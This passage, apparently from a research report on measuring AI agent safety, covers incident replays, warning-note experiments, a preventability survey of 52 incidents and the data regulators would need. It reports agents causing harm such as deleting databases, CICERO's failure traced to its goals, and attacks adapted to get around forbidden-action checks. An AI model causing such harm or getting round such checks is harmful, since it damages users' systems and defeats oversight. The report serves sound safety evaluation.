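Five current models caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. At first, they didn't reproduce the harm in 51 of the replays. Older models or repaired replays later reproduced it in 39 of these, which raised the share of replays that reproduced the harm to 89%.

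Wang and colleagues then tested warnings. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replays in which it had caused harm at least twice in three attempts, and added a note after every tool output:

| Change to the replay | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
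| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 62% for the others |
| The rule again in the user's message, where a rule existed | 67–80% |

The neutral note shows that harm fell because of what the warning said. Wang and colleagues had picked replays with a lot of harm, so some decline was likely by chance alone, and any interruption might have made a model more careful. But harm stayed high with the neutral note, so neither explanation accounts for the fall.

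The experiment can't show how much harm such warnings would prevent in practice, because whoever wrote them already knew what would go wrong. A real safeguard has to recognise the hazard first. Suppose a warning cuts harm from 90% to 50% whenever it appears, but the software recognises only one hazard in ten. Harm then falls from 90% to 86%.

The replays also can't show how often agents meet these hazards in ordinary use, and a safeguard's effect on total harm depends on that frequency. The 18–33% is a share of sessions in which Wang and colleagues had placed a hazard, and they started from incidents that somebody had found worth reporting.

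Real products may also behave differently. Wang and colleagues ran ten replays in two finished coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, all in the same replay. In the Replit case, both asked for permission before doing anything risky.

Replays are better at revealing side effects. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm. But one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Users who find a safeguard that obstructive may switch it off, and the replay wouldn't show that either.

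### Judging each incident separately

The easiest approach is to read about each incident and judge whether a safeguard would have prevented it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, did this for 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They considered safeguards in the software around a model, such as permission checks, output filters and sandboxes, which isolate a program from other systems. They judged 40 incidents fully preventable and 11 partly preventable. The exception was CICERO, Meta's game-playing AI, whose failure they attributed mainly to the model's goals.

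The coders judged that working safeguards could have prevented 77% of incidents. Real safeguards would prevent fewer, because they have bugs, gaps and impatient users. If they typically worked half the time, they would prevent 20 of the 40 preventable incidents, or 38% of the total.

Hindsight makes the judgement easier still, because a coder who knows that an agent deleted a database can always think of a rule against deleting databases. But the coder judges only the action that happened, even though an attacker blocked by the rule will try another. In the ROGUE-AI replays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 7 of 144 sessions with checks such as lists of forbidden actions. When the researchers adapted the attack or hazard in some of these replays to get around the checks, the model caused harm in 22 of 69 sessions.

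The sample also leaves out every system that caused no incident. If nine in ten systems already had permission checks, and incidents were as common in those systems as in the rest, the checks would be useless, no matter how many incidents a coder thought they could have stopped.

Ng and colleagues reasonably treat their survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident. Coding incidents this way can suggest which safeguards are worth testing in an experiment, and replaying a particular incident can then test the coder's judgement about it.

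### What a regulator or developer would need to release

Most of these designs need data that only developers hold, and current reporting laws don't make them public. The most useful releases would be these:

| Data | Why an analyst needs them |
|---|---|
| Use by model version, country and week, with separate counts for risky uses such as conversations about self-harm | To calculate rates, and to compare changes before and after a safeguard |
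| The date each safeguard began, changed or ended, who received it, and why the developer chose that date | To separate planned safeguards from reactions to incidents |
| Incidents that a common search finds in every developer's records | To make recording equal, or at least to measure how unequal it is |
| Comparison harms from the same search | To check for uneven recording that remains |
| Rates of harmful replies under fixed graders, with and without each safeguard | To measure the intermediate step for the front-door method |
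| The lottery results and outcomes of randomised rollouts, including unfavourable ones | To estimate effects without confounding by attention to safety |
| For each serious incident, the model version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the tool outputs | To replay the incident |

Incident reports usually omit nearly everything in the last row. Of the 51 claims that Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce at first, 11 depended on a product detail that the report had left out.

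Sidhu and colleagues observe that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor and report, so a common search would need a shared definition. The search could cover a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the harm, a random sample of a million will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The search should use the same method before and after a safeguard begins, and people should check some of the conversations it doesn't flag.

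A regulator or an independent auditor could run the search on the developer's own computers and take away only the counts for each model version and week, so private conversations would stay with the developer. Those counts would be more useful for studying safety practices than additional news reports, because they would include the models and weeks in which nothing went wrong.
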